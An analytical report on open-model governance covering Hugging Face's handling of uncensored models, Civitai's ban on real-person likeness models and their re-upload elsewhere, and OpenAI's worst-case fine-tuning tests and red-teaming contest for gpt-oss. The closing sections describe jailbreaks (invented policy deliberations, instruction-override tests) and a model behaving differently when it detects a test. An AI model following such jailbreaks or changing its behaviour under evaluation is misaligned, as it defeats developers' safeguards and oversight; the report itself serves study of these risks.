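Hugging Face relies on its users to find problems. Anyone can report a model from the model's page by choosing a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and adding a description. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. The company has said it prefers to let users and uploaders resolve conflicts themselves and intervenes only when necessary. Open-source software projects often work like this, with regular contributors reviewing one another's changes and arguing over the rules.

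Choksi, Mandel and Benthall looked for similar groups around AI models in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (2025). They collected data on 1,122,334 models from 247,838 uploaders, covering May 2022 to December 2024, along with every comment and proposed change. Only 94,997 of the models, or 8.5 per cent, had any discussion. Those models had 317,669 contributions, an average of just over three each.

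Most models soon became obsolete. Some groups of users moved from one model to the next, and only a few communities stayed with a model for long. Choksi and colleagues conclude that this lack of lasting communities hinders governance, and they trace the lack partly to the nature of models. Programmers can repair software a line at a time and see who wrote each line, which gives them a reason to stay and something to discuss. Developers usually publish a model as a finished product and rarely update it, and few outsiders could afford to train a better one.

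The figures understate how much discussion takes place because they exclude Reddit, Discord and GitHub, where many users talk about models. But a warning on Discord may never reach Hugging Face's moderators or the next person who opens the model's page. The GPT-4chan discussion was effective partly because many people already knew about the model from YouTube. An obscure derivative with the same faults could stay on Hugging Face for years without a comment.

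Attention is also very uneven. Osborne and colleagues, whose analysis Choksi and colleagues cite, found that fewer than 1 per cent of models on Hugging Face accounted for most downloads and likes. This ought to make some kinds of oversight easier, because the platform could cover most of what people download by examining 20,000 of its two million models. Checking the most downloaded models is a good way to catch a popular medical model that gives wrong doses, for example.

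Focusing on popular models is a poor way to catch deliberate misuse, since a model that a few dozen people use for fraud or blackmail can do serious damage. Moderators would have to find it among the other 99 per cent, where documentation is often thin. Choksi and colleagues cite a study by Pepe and colleagues in which training datasets were listed for 14 per cent of models and licences for 31 per cent. Hugging Face can hardly judge a model by where it came from if its page doesn't include that information.

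### Counting uncensored models

The policy is harder to apply to uncensored models than it was to GPT-4chan. Anyone who has an open-weight model's files can undo its training to refuse harmful requests, and many people upload the modified models to Hugging Face. Unlike GPT-4chan, most of these models have no particular harmful purpose. They answer questions about tax or cooking as the original would, but also answer questions it would have refused.

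Journalists have published several counts of them.

| Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Models modified with one common technique |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models modified with the same technique |
| July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged with any of three terms for missing safeguards |
| By October 2026 | Over 8,000 | Results for one search phrase |

The first two figures come from an NPR report, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The July figure is from Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, and the last is from CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

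These figures don't form a single series. The July count covers more terms than the May one but is only slightly higher, which suggests that the journalists or their sources counted differently. The CBS and NPR figures are the closest to comparable, because the CBS search phrase is the name of the technique in the NPR figures. Together they would imply growth of about a third between May and October. Search results can also include pages that only mention a term, and they miss any uncensored model whose uploader called it something else.

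The figures probably all count pages on the site, not distinct models. If ten people each upload a compressed version of the same uncensored model, that could add ten to the total. The increase since 2024 is still too large for counting methods to explain. The number of models modified with this one technique rose about tenfold, while Hugging Face as a whole roughly doubled between the end of 2024 and 2026. WXXI News attributes the growth to new software that does in minutes what used to take an expert.

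Even 8,000 models would be only about 0.4 per cent of those on the site, but that share is a poor measure of availability because a person needs just one. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an uncensored version. If that is even roughly true of the leading models, stopping the total from growing would make little difference to someone looking for an uncensored model.

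### The argument over hosting them

The most practical reason to host uncensored models is security work. Defenders of computer systems often need to reproduce an attack, and a model trained to refuse questions about attacks can get in their way. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models also help investigators catch criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, said that police could use them to simulate terrorist plots. Hugging Face ran into this problem after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. According to CBS News, the safeguards on closed models blocked part of its investigation, so it turned to open-weight ones. This shows the value of models that defenders can run themselves, but CBS did not report that Hugging Face needed any with their safeguards removed.

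The developer of one tool for removing refusals also makes a political argument for unrestricted models. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what AI models may say, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He thinks models are tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. If only powerful people have unrestricted models, he argues, they will stay in power for good.

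He is right that refusal training reflects the choices of a few companies, and users also complain that chatbots refuse innocent questions. But removing all refusals is a much cruder response than training a model to follow different rules. Someone who dislikes one company's rules can, for instance, train a model to discuss drugs frankly with addiction counsellors while still declining to help with a bombing.

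The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal, because people run these models on their own computers, where nobody can observe them. WXXI News reports that users on X said they had made pornography with uncensored models, and that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research an attack on a building in the United States. It also reports that a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls was directed to a tool for removing safeguards. These anecdotes don't show how often such attempts succeed, or whether the users could have found the same information elsewhere.

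Hunter worries more about how the models respond than about the facts they give. A search engine may return dangerous instructions, but it doesn't praise the person who asked for them. In demonstrations, he has seen some of the models cheerfully praise a user's idea of building a bomb, and he fears the effect on someone with no other company.

How much difference hosting makes depends on who wants the model. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that there is still a gap between that and offering finished models to everyone. Better tools for removing safeguards have narrowed the gap but not closed it. A takedown would mostly affect people acting on impulse, who are more likely to download a ready-made model than to make one. It would also inconvenience a small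 security firm more than an organised criminal group.

Taking down every uncensored model would still leave other ways to get dangerous information. Within a week, Mindgard used conversation to get past the refusals of an unmodified version of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and then obtained information about making weapons. Mindgard told Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News published its report. Even some experts are undecided. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how a model's refusals work and how people can disable them, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

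### One removal, and many models left up

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose name described it as uncensored and for offensive cyber operations. It is the clearest documented removal of an uncensored model that year. The decision was easy in principle, because the uploader had announced a purpose that the content policy forbids.

But other models with similar descriptions stayed up. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same uploader was still offering another uncensored GLM-5.3, which was gated, and had updated one of several other models in the previous few days. A different uploader described a GLM-5.3 derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by having it write working ransomware. This model seems to breach the ban on generating malicious code at least as clearly as the one Hugging Face removed. The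 company did not answer questions about why it removed one model and not the others.

A rule based on purpose is easy to evade, because an uploader can delete the word "offensive" from a model's name without changing its weights. The model would be just as useful to an attacker, but moderators would lose their best evidence. If Hugging Face enforced the rule strictly, uploaders might mostly learn to write blander descriptions. That would help somewhat, since fewer people searching for an attack tool would find one, but it would also make the remaining models harder to monitor.

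Read strictly, the duty that followed Australia's intervention might also cover a large share of the uncensored language models on the site, because an uploader who has deliberately removed a model's refusals will struggle to claim to have minimised the risk that it produces pro-terror material. Much depends on what counts as "appropriate steps", and a warning or an access gate might be enough. Thousands of these models remain on the site, which suggests that Hugging Face does not read the clause so strictly, or has not applied it to them.

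Hugging Face's record on sexual images also points to slow enforcement, even where the rules are explicit. The OECD incident database entry *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that AI Forensics, a European research group, tested nine image-editing tools on the site and found that seven produced fake nude images without any attempt to get around safeguards. Nine tools are too few to show how common the problem is. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai users moved some of the site's models of real people there when Civitai banned such models.

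For Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, journalists sent Hugging Face a list of the pages they had reviewed. The company replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report anything they found. It did not say whether it was searching for deepfake porn models itself. None of the prolific uploaders had lost their accounts when the article appeared. A platform that waits for reports will mostly learn about models that a journalist or researcher has investigated.

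Regulators may push Hugging Face to do more. MLex reports that the European Commission has said it is examining the findings on fake nudes. The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Gorwa and Veale thought in 2024 that Hugging Face was probably well below that. Model-sharing sites have few direct visitors compared with social networks, even when the models shared there affect many more people. Smaller platforms must still enforce their own terms proportionately, so Hugging Face's long list of prohibitions could matter if a regulator compares it with what is on the site.

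Nvidia's purchase has not visibly changed the rules so far. ConductAtlas captured the content policy again on 21 October 2026, more than a month after the announcement, and had recorded no revision since it began tracking the document. The GLM-5.3 takedown also came after the announcement, but Hugging Face has not explained it, so we can't tell whether Nvidia was involved. In July, Nvidia had joined more than 70 companies in a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The letter addressed what governments should allow, so a company could sign it and still decide not to host a model advertised for cyberattacks.

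## Civitai: rules on models of real people

Civitai, which opened in November 2022, specialises in AI models that generate images. It became the main place to share models that imitate real people. Nearly all of these people were women, and they apparently had not consented. Civitai banned all such models in May 2025, but users had already copied many of them, and thousands soon reappeared on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind.

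### How a small file adds a likeness

An image model such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. It can draw a woman in a red coat, but it can't reliably draw a particular woman unless it was trained on many pictures of her. Fine-tuning can train it to draw her, but fine-tuning the whole model takes a lot of computing power and produces another file as large as the original.

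Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes fewer computing resources than changing a model's weights directly, because it leaves them alone and trains a small set of extra numbers. A model stores most of its weights in large grids. For each grid it adjusts, LoRA trains two narrow grids that multiply together to give one of the original size, which the software adds to the original. Changing a 1,000 by 1,000 grid directly means changing a million numbers, while two narrow grids of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 hold only 16,000 in total.

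The finished file, called an adapter, works only when loaded with a compatible base model, which can then place the person in any scene it can draw. The adapter supplies only the likeness, so one made entirely from red-carpet photographs can still help produce pornography. Making an adapter no longer takes much skill. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found from tutorials and model descriptions that a small set of photographs and a good home computer were enough.

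Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found that 221,304 of the 231,252 Civitai models they studied were adapters, and that about 15 per cent of the adapters imitated particular people. They describe a site built around personalising image models, with social features that encourage people to make and share new versions. Uploaders could also tag a model "Celebrity", which made it easy to find.

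Civitai's users could also pay one another in Buzz, a virtual currency they bought at 1,000 to the dollar. They used it to tip the makers of models they liked, and from October 2023 they could offer a "bounty" for a new model or image. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described at least one bounty for the likeness of a private person with no significant online presence.

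Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 bounties from the feature's launch to January 2025. They confirmed 323 requests to depict a real person, 289 of them for women. They classified only 24 of the 323 as adult, based mainly on Civitai's ratings of the example pictures, which are weak evidence of what the buyers did with the results.

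Bounties paid only $5 or $6 on average, and Hawkins and colleagues estimated that tips for all models tagged "Celebrity" totaled roughly $1,500. Most people who made these models probably wanted attention or wanted the pictures for themselves.

### What the Oxford study counted

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute used Civitai's API to collect every model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They first checked the tag and found that it almost always marked a model for making photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person, usually named in the title. The search returned 34,439 models with a total of 14,908,183 downloads, an average of about 430 each.

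The number of models depends on uploaders using the tag correctly, and it leaves out models shared privately. Downloads are a loose measure of harm, because one person might download 50 models and never use them while another makes thousands of pictures with one.

Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two covered mixed groups. Actors and others in film and television accounted for 46, musicians for 25, performers in adult films for 14 and internet personalities for 13. Further down the list, the people depicted were less famous. More than 1,000 models had a tag that mentioned Instagram, and one woman depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

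A few accounts uploaded many of the models. About half of the 2,804 people who had posted these models had posted only one, but a single account had posted 975. Suspending a few dozen accounts might therefore have slowed the supply considerably, though their owners could have opened new ones.

For a second count, Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer image model from Black Forest Labs, and labelled each version.

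| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion versions examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Of these, models of a real person | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux versions examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Of these, models of a real person | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

About 96 per cent of the models of real people depicted women. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the Civitai sample included only LoRA adapters and the study used a different popularity threshold for each site, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain all of it. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. When a developer releases a better base model, people can also use it to make better likenesses of real people.

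The study is less certain about how many of the models served to make pornography. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2 per cent "nude". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that people hid the purpose of their models to stay within Civitai's rules. Some descriptions support this, including one that said the maker had trained the model on explicit pictures. For ethical reasons the team generated no images, so they couldn't test the suspicion. (Hawkins also worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells closed image generators, during the research.)

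### From press reports to a ban

Until 2025 Civitai allowed models of real people but forbade users to portray them in "any mature or suggestive context". Moderators mostly judged the example pictures on a model's page, so an uploader who chose modest pictures could offer a model that others used to make pornography on their own computers. People could ask Civitai to remove a model of themselves, but only if they knew it existed.

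The news site 404 Media applied the first sustained pressure. It reported that executives at OctoML, the company that ran Civitai's image generator, had said they were producing images for the site that "could be categorized as child pornography", and that users were also trying to make sexual images of real people. Civitai and OctoML responded with new measures against abuse, but models of real people stayed on the site. In *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, 404 Media pointed out that the payment company Stripe refused to serve sex workers while handling payments for sites such as Civitai.

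In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people, though it continued to host models of them. In 2025 payment companies began to press it for further restrictions. Civitai first banned several kinds of fetish content, stopped people earning money from the likenesses of real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes did not satisfy its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai announced in May that it would have to stop taking card payments on May 23.

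On 22 May, the day before the cut-off, Civitai banned all models and images of real people. The rule covered celebrities and private individuals, and it applied even to innocent pictures. For example, fan art of Indiana Jones was banned if it looked like Harrison Ford.

Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and says the company had to complete it within the week. It also cites the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed days earlier, and the EU's AI Act.

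Pressure from payment companies explains the ban better than the law does. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic media. Neither law forbids hosting a model that generates ordinary images of an actor such as Harrison Ford, so Civitai could have complied with both by adopting a much narrower rule. The payment partners also set the deadline. Civitai had some reason to blame outsiders, since it expected the ban to anger its users, but losing card payments was a real and immediate threat to its income.

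Press coverage and the new laws may still have contributed by making payment companies nervous. 404 Media credits its own reporting with part of the pressure. That is plausible, but no payment company has publicly said what persuaded it. Objections from researchers, reporters and the women depicted had not been enough to make Civitai change its general rule, but it did so within weeks under pressure from companies that could cut off its income.

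Payment companies' power over Civitai is also worrying, because they answer to neither the women depicted nor Civitai's users, and they don't have to explain which content they will accept. They had pushed Civitai to drop legal fetish content before it banned models of real people. The ban also removed models of Vladimir Putin, which people might have used for satire.

### Where the removed files went

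Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to figures that Wagner and Cetinic later gave 404 Media. This is well above the Oxford count of 34,439, but five more months of uploads at December's rate would have raised that count to about 46,000, and some models never had the tag.

Users began organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai said that payment companies were forcing it to change its policies. Civitai then gave uploaders "a short period of time" to retrieve their own files before it deleted them. This was fair to people who had made harmless models, but it also gave the archivists more time. Adapters are small, and volunteers wrote software to transfer them in batches.

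In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the total. Their pages had names such as "Test model", and nothing on them indicated whom the models depicted. A separate website run by the archivists matched each page to its original name and sample pictures. The Discord group had hundreds of members, who were still adding files.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Hawkins and colleagues read its content policy as forbidding models of people who had not consented, but 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly banned models of real people.

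The copies would have been fairly easy to detect. Civitai identifies every file by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and an exact copy has the same hash. Wagner and Cetinic had a spreadsheet of the deleted models and their hashes, and 404 Media used it to find the copies. Hugging Face could have checked its own files against a similar list. Anyone can change a file's hash by altering the file slightly, but the archivists had reason not to, since their website relied partly on hashes to identify models.

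Other users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July it "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, again under pressure from payment companies, 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The same pressure would probably affect Hugging Face less, because it relies more on business customers.

The ban still made these models harder to get. People who had once found them by typing an actress's name into Civitai's search box now had to know about the archive. That probably stopped many casual users, but hardly any members of the Discord group.

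More popular files can remain openly available even after the original upload is gone. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older version of the image model, disappeared from the company Runway's original page on Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people had copies and uploaded them openly. Around the start of 2025, Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than 3 million downloads of the model a month on Hugging Face.

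Stable Diffusion was trained on part of LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned images. After researchers found child sexual abuse material among the images, the non-profit LAION withdrew its datasets, cleaned them and republished them. This was better than deletion alone because developers could switch to the corrected version and keep working, but it did not change models already trained on the old one. Wagner and Cetinic point out that cleaning the dataset also has little effect on adapters, whose makers collect their own pictures and rarely disclose them.

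### Whose rules the makers follow

In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) asked 19 people in the United States who make and share image models how they decide what is responsible. Seventeen had other jobs and made models as a hobby, and two took commissions. Their work included anime characters, hairstyles, portraits and football memes. Kang and colleagues interviewed each person for 75 to 90 minutes, showed them a guideline based on Civitai's safety rules and asked for their reactions to two mock-up tools for recording where a model came from.

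All 19 recognised that models for child abuse images or realistic depictions of identifiable people could cause harm, and 12 wanted platforms to ban seriously harmful models. Seven had doubts about strict rules. Some said they could not promise that their models were safe, because they had built them on other people's models and could not see how strangers used them. One had found pornography other people made with his model. The maker of football memes, who trained his models on pictures of players, thought a ban on models of real people would be unfair to humour like his.

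The interviewees paid more attention to other makers than to written policies. Seventeen relied on a community for advice, feedback or testing, most often on Discord. These groups had firm rules against copying a member's model or using it without credit, and could expel people who broke them. They were less strict about explicit material, which one interviewee said they did not police unless it harmed a member. A community that takes responsibility seriously can therefore still fail to protect people outside it, such as an actress whose likeness a member uses.

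The designers of the attribution tools want people to be able to trace a model's sources, but many of the makers interviewed hoped instead to use the tools to protect their reputations, set limits on use and show that a stranger's misuse was not their fault. Some also saw a label on each picture as free advertising. The interviewees were mostly reacting to mock-ups, so the study is better evidence of what they wanted from such tools than of how they would use them every day.

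Twelve of the 19 makers shared models on private Discord servers, and six of those shared them nowhere else. They trusted the members, felt less need to write disclaimers and worried less about theft. One man who did use Civitai feared that its reputation for pornography would make people suspicious of his own harmless model. Private sharing may be innocent, but neither a platform's moderators nor researchers like the Oxford team can count the models shared this way. If stricter public rules drive more makers to private servers, counts of public models will fall faster than the number of models in use.

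Interviews with nineteen volunteers can't show how common any of this is. Kang and colleagues recruited partly through Discord and through introductions from earlier interviewees, which tends to favor people who value their communities. People also like to sound responsible in interviews, a problem the team noticed in its pilot sessions and tried to reduce. Someone who has uploaded 975 models of celebrities is unlikely to volunteer for a study of responsible practice. Makers in other countries also face different laws, and Kang and colleagues note, for example, that Civitai left the UK because of the Online Safety Act.

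### Civitai since the ban

Civitai did not enforce its rules consistently. Before it banned bounties for real people, it was supposed to put a notice on them saying that only work-safe pictures were allowed and how the person depicted could request removal. Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 86 per cent of the non-adult requests but only 58 per cent of the adult ones, where it mattered most. Requests to depict real people were still on the site when they wrote in January 2026, well over a year after the ban. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that people could still access the responses too. Some of these may have been old pages that nobody had taken down, though such pages can still lead to working models.

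When Civitai announced the ban, it said it was working with industry partners on ways to verify consent, so that some models of real people might return. The bounties show how hard verifying consent would be. When other users questioned one request, the man who had posted it said the pictures were of his wife. Nobody on the site could check this, and she had no way to confirm or deny it.

Developers' rules have also affected Civitai. In July 2025 Stability AI prohibited using its models for sexually explicit content, and Civitai removed the company's core models from its own image generator (Civitai, *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025).

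Payment companies have since influenced how Civitai organizes its whole business. In October 2025 Civitai relaunched Civitai Green, a separate site without adult content that accepted card payments. According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, a guide to rival services, the main address became the site without adult content in April 2026, and mature material moved to civitai.red. That site was still running in July. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026), a competitor's sales page, states that civitai.red takes only cryptocurrency. If so, card companies have lost most of their influence over the part of Civitai where people are most likely to misuse a model of a real person, and the ban there now depends much more on Civitai's moderators and the law.

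## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing before weights are published

Hugging Face and Civitai mostly acted on harmful models after people had uploaded them, but OpenAI tried to estimate the harm before it published its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. Its staff trained the larger model to help with biological and computer attacks, then compared the result with models that people could already use. They also asked outsiders to review the method.

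The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has about 21 billion and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI published the models with a usage policy and under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and redistribute them freely. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models, and that it would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

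### Filtered data and refusals

OpenAI first removed harmful material, especially about dangerous biology, from the training data, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. It then trained the models to refuse harmful requests. On standard refusal tests, both models did about as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.

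The gpt-oss models were worse than o4-mini at following a business's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, where users tried to trick the model into saying "access granted", the smaller gpt-oss model resisted 64 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for o4-mini. A company that builds a product on gpt-oss therefore can't rely as much on written instructions to keep users within its rules.

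OpenAI also decided not to train the models' written reasoning to look acceptable. Its earlier research had found that such training can remove signs of misbehaviour from the reasoning without stopping the misbehaviour. Outsiders can therefore monitor the reasoning, but it may contain false or offensive text that they need to filter before showing it to users.

The reduction in biology data had little visible effect. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, after training both models to stop refusing. The two scored about the same on both biology and general tests. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, suggest that if removing the data made so little difference, an attacker might not gain much by putting it back.

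### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That rate shows how the model responds to ordinary users, but an attacker can remove the refusals and train the model further. Wallace and colleagues did both in a worst-case test they call malicious fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They made one version of gpt-oss-120b for biology and one for cybersecurity, and did not release either. OpenAI also tracks whether models could speed up AI research, but the researchers left that out because gpt-oss was far from the company's threshold and a little more training was unlikely to close the gap.

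OpenAI calls this threshold "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat, beyond the help they could get elsewhere. The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. They also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

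OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology. It could offer that product because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, behind safeguards the company controlled. With gpt-oss, OpenAI had to assume that an attacker would remove every safeguard.

### What the tests found

The biology version generally did better than the other open-weight models and worse than o3.

| Biology test | Expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
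|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36% | Lower | Clearly better than all three |
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |

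OpenAI calculated the expert scores in different ways, so they cannot be compared across rows. The fine-tuned model beat the experts only on the long answers. The version OpenAI planned to release scored zero on that test because it refused to answer, so a developer that tested only that version would have missed the ability.

The one-point lead over o3 means little. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on assessing open-weight models before release, reports a score for gpt-oss-120b that is 1.2 points below o3's on the same test. The difference may be because Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card covers the released one.

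SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four further sets of questions. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. In a wider assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio rated it below o3 in reliability and depth. The claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3 therefore depends on OpenAI's own tests and SecureBio's wider assessment, because the scores on SecureBio's question sets don't support it on their own.

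Fine-tuning made less difference in cybersecurity. On professional-level puzzles that require breaking into deliberately flawed software, the cyber version scored 3 points below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most of the original model's failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach.

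An attacker can also keep trying. If a model solves a puzzle with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 10 per cent per attempt, 14 attempts give about a 77 per cent chance. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so Wallace and colleagues adjusted the formula for this and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent on the professional puzzles. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection.

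OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues also judged that gpt-oss added little to what other open-weight models could do, and both findings contributed to the decision to publish. They had not fine-tuned the other models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But their training data was small and incomplete, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so a better-prepared attacker might make the model more dangerous than the tests showed.

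### What the reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that tests AI systems) and Daniel Kang (a researcher who studies AI and hacking) to review the method. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question its authors. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

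Some of these changes affected the tests. OpenAI added training data on correcting lab procedures, replaced an outdated virology test and created a test from procedures that were not online, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It also separated refusals from real failures in its results.

It gave reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted every test to let the model generate several attempts and pick the best. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little more from it.
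- They wanted to drop the test on published lab procedures from the risk threshold because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI said that dropping it would leave a major gap.
- They wanted to know how much an attacker could gain by combining closed models with an open one that answers what the closed ones refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in questions, so the comparison would reveal little.

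The last reply is reasonable for those questions, but it doesn't address the reviewers' concern, because a real attacker would ask harmful questions, which closed models are more likely to refuse. OpenAI did not explain what happened to the eight less urgent recommendations it did not act on.

Even so, the gpt-oss review is an unusually clear feedback loop. The reviewers reported problems while OpenAI could still change the tests and withhold the weights, and readers can see much of what it did in response. However, OpenAI chose the reviewers and made the final decision.

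### Small additions to a growing total

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, so OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that they had caught up with gpt-oss on many of the biology tests. Their release lowered the marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss, although gpt-oss itself was no safer. The next developer could add gpt-oss to its own comparison.

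Wallace and colleagues warn that such small steps could take open models to High, or to the more serious "Critical" level. They recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds.

A defender of judging releases by marginal risk can reply that OpenAI does not control the total risk. If it had withheld gpt-oss, an attacker could have used Kimi K2, while researchers and businesses would have lost a useful model. That is a good argument about a single release, but every developer can make it at the same time by pointing to the others, and then nobody decides whether the total risk has become too high.

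A fixed limit avoids this problem because it does not rise when a competitor publishes a model. OpenAI's High threshold worked partly this way. But OpenAI set the threshold and ran most of the tests. It also did not say in the model card whether it would publish a model that reached High but was no more capable than its open-weight rivals.

The question has become more pressing because open-weight models may since have reached the general capability level of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High in biology in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The index does not measure biological risk, but Wallace and colleagues had already warned that even small open models might eventually reach High.

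Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, and reserve the most intensive testing for open models that surpass them. Few open-weight models would currently qualify for that testing, but one slightly behind the best closed models could still be dangerous without its safeguards.

Paskov and colleagues argue for proportional evaluation, on the grounds that existing tests mostly suit closed models and miss risks particular to open ones. The gpt-oss results support them, since the model scored zero on the questions about biological threats before fine-tuning and above the experts afterwards. The main objection is cost, because few small developers could afford a test that assumes an attacker with a million-dollar budget, though a developer publishing a much weaker model would not need one.

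### A public contest after release

On the day it published the weights, OpenAI opened a contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b. Infosecurity Magazine reported a prize fund of $500,000. Ten winners were to receive $50,000 each, and the judges included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. More than 5,900 people took part, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from a German research centre whose team placed in the top 20. The contest received only 207 submissions.

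*Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by fellow contestant ndurner, describes how one winning team got past the model's rules by adding invented deliberations about an invented policy to its requests. The method was new, but it exploited a weakness that OpenAI had already measured, the model's poor resistance to users who try to override its instructions. MCML's team also studied ways around safeguards that depend on a model's reasoning.

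According to ndurner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the same contestant received an honourable mention for finding that the model behaved inconsistently when it appeared to detect a test. If a model does worse when it detects a test, developers may underestimate what it can do. The contest covered only the smaller model, so the finding does not show that OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-120b were wrong.

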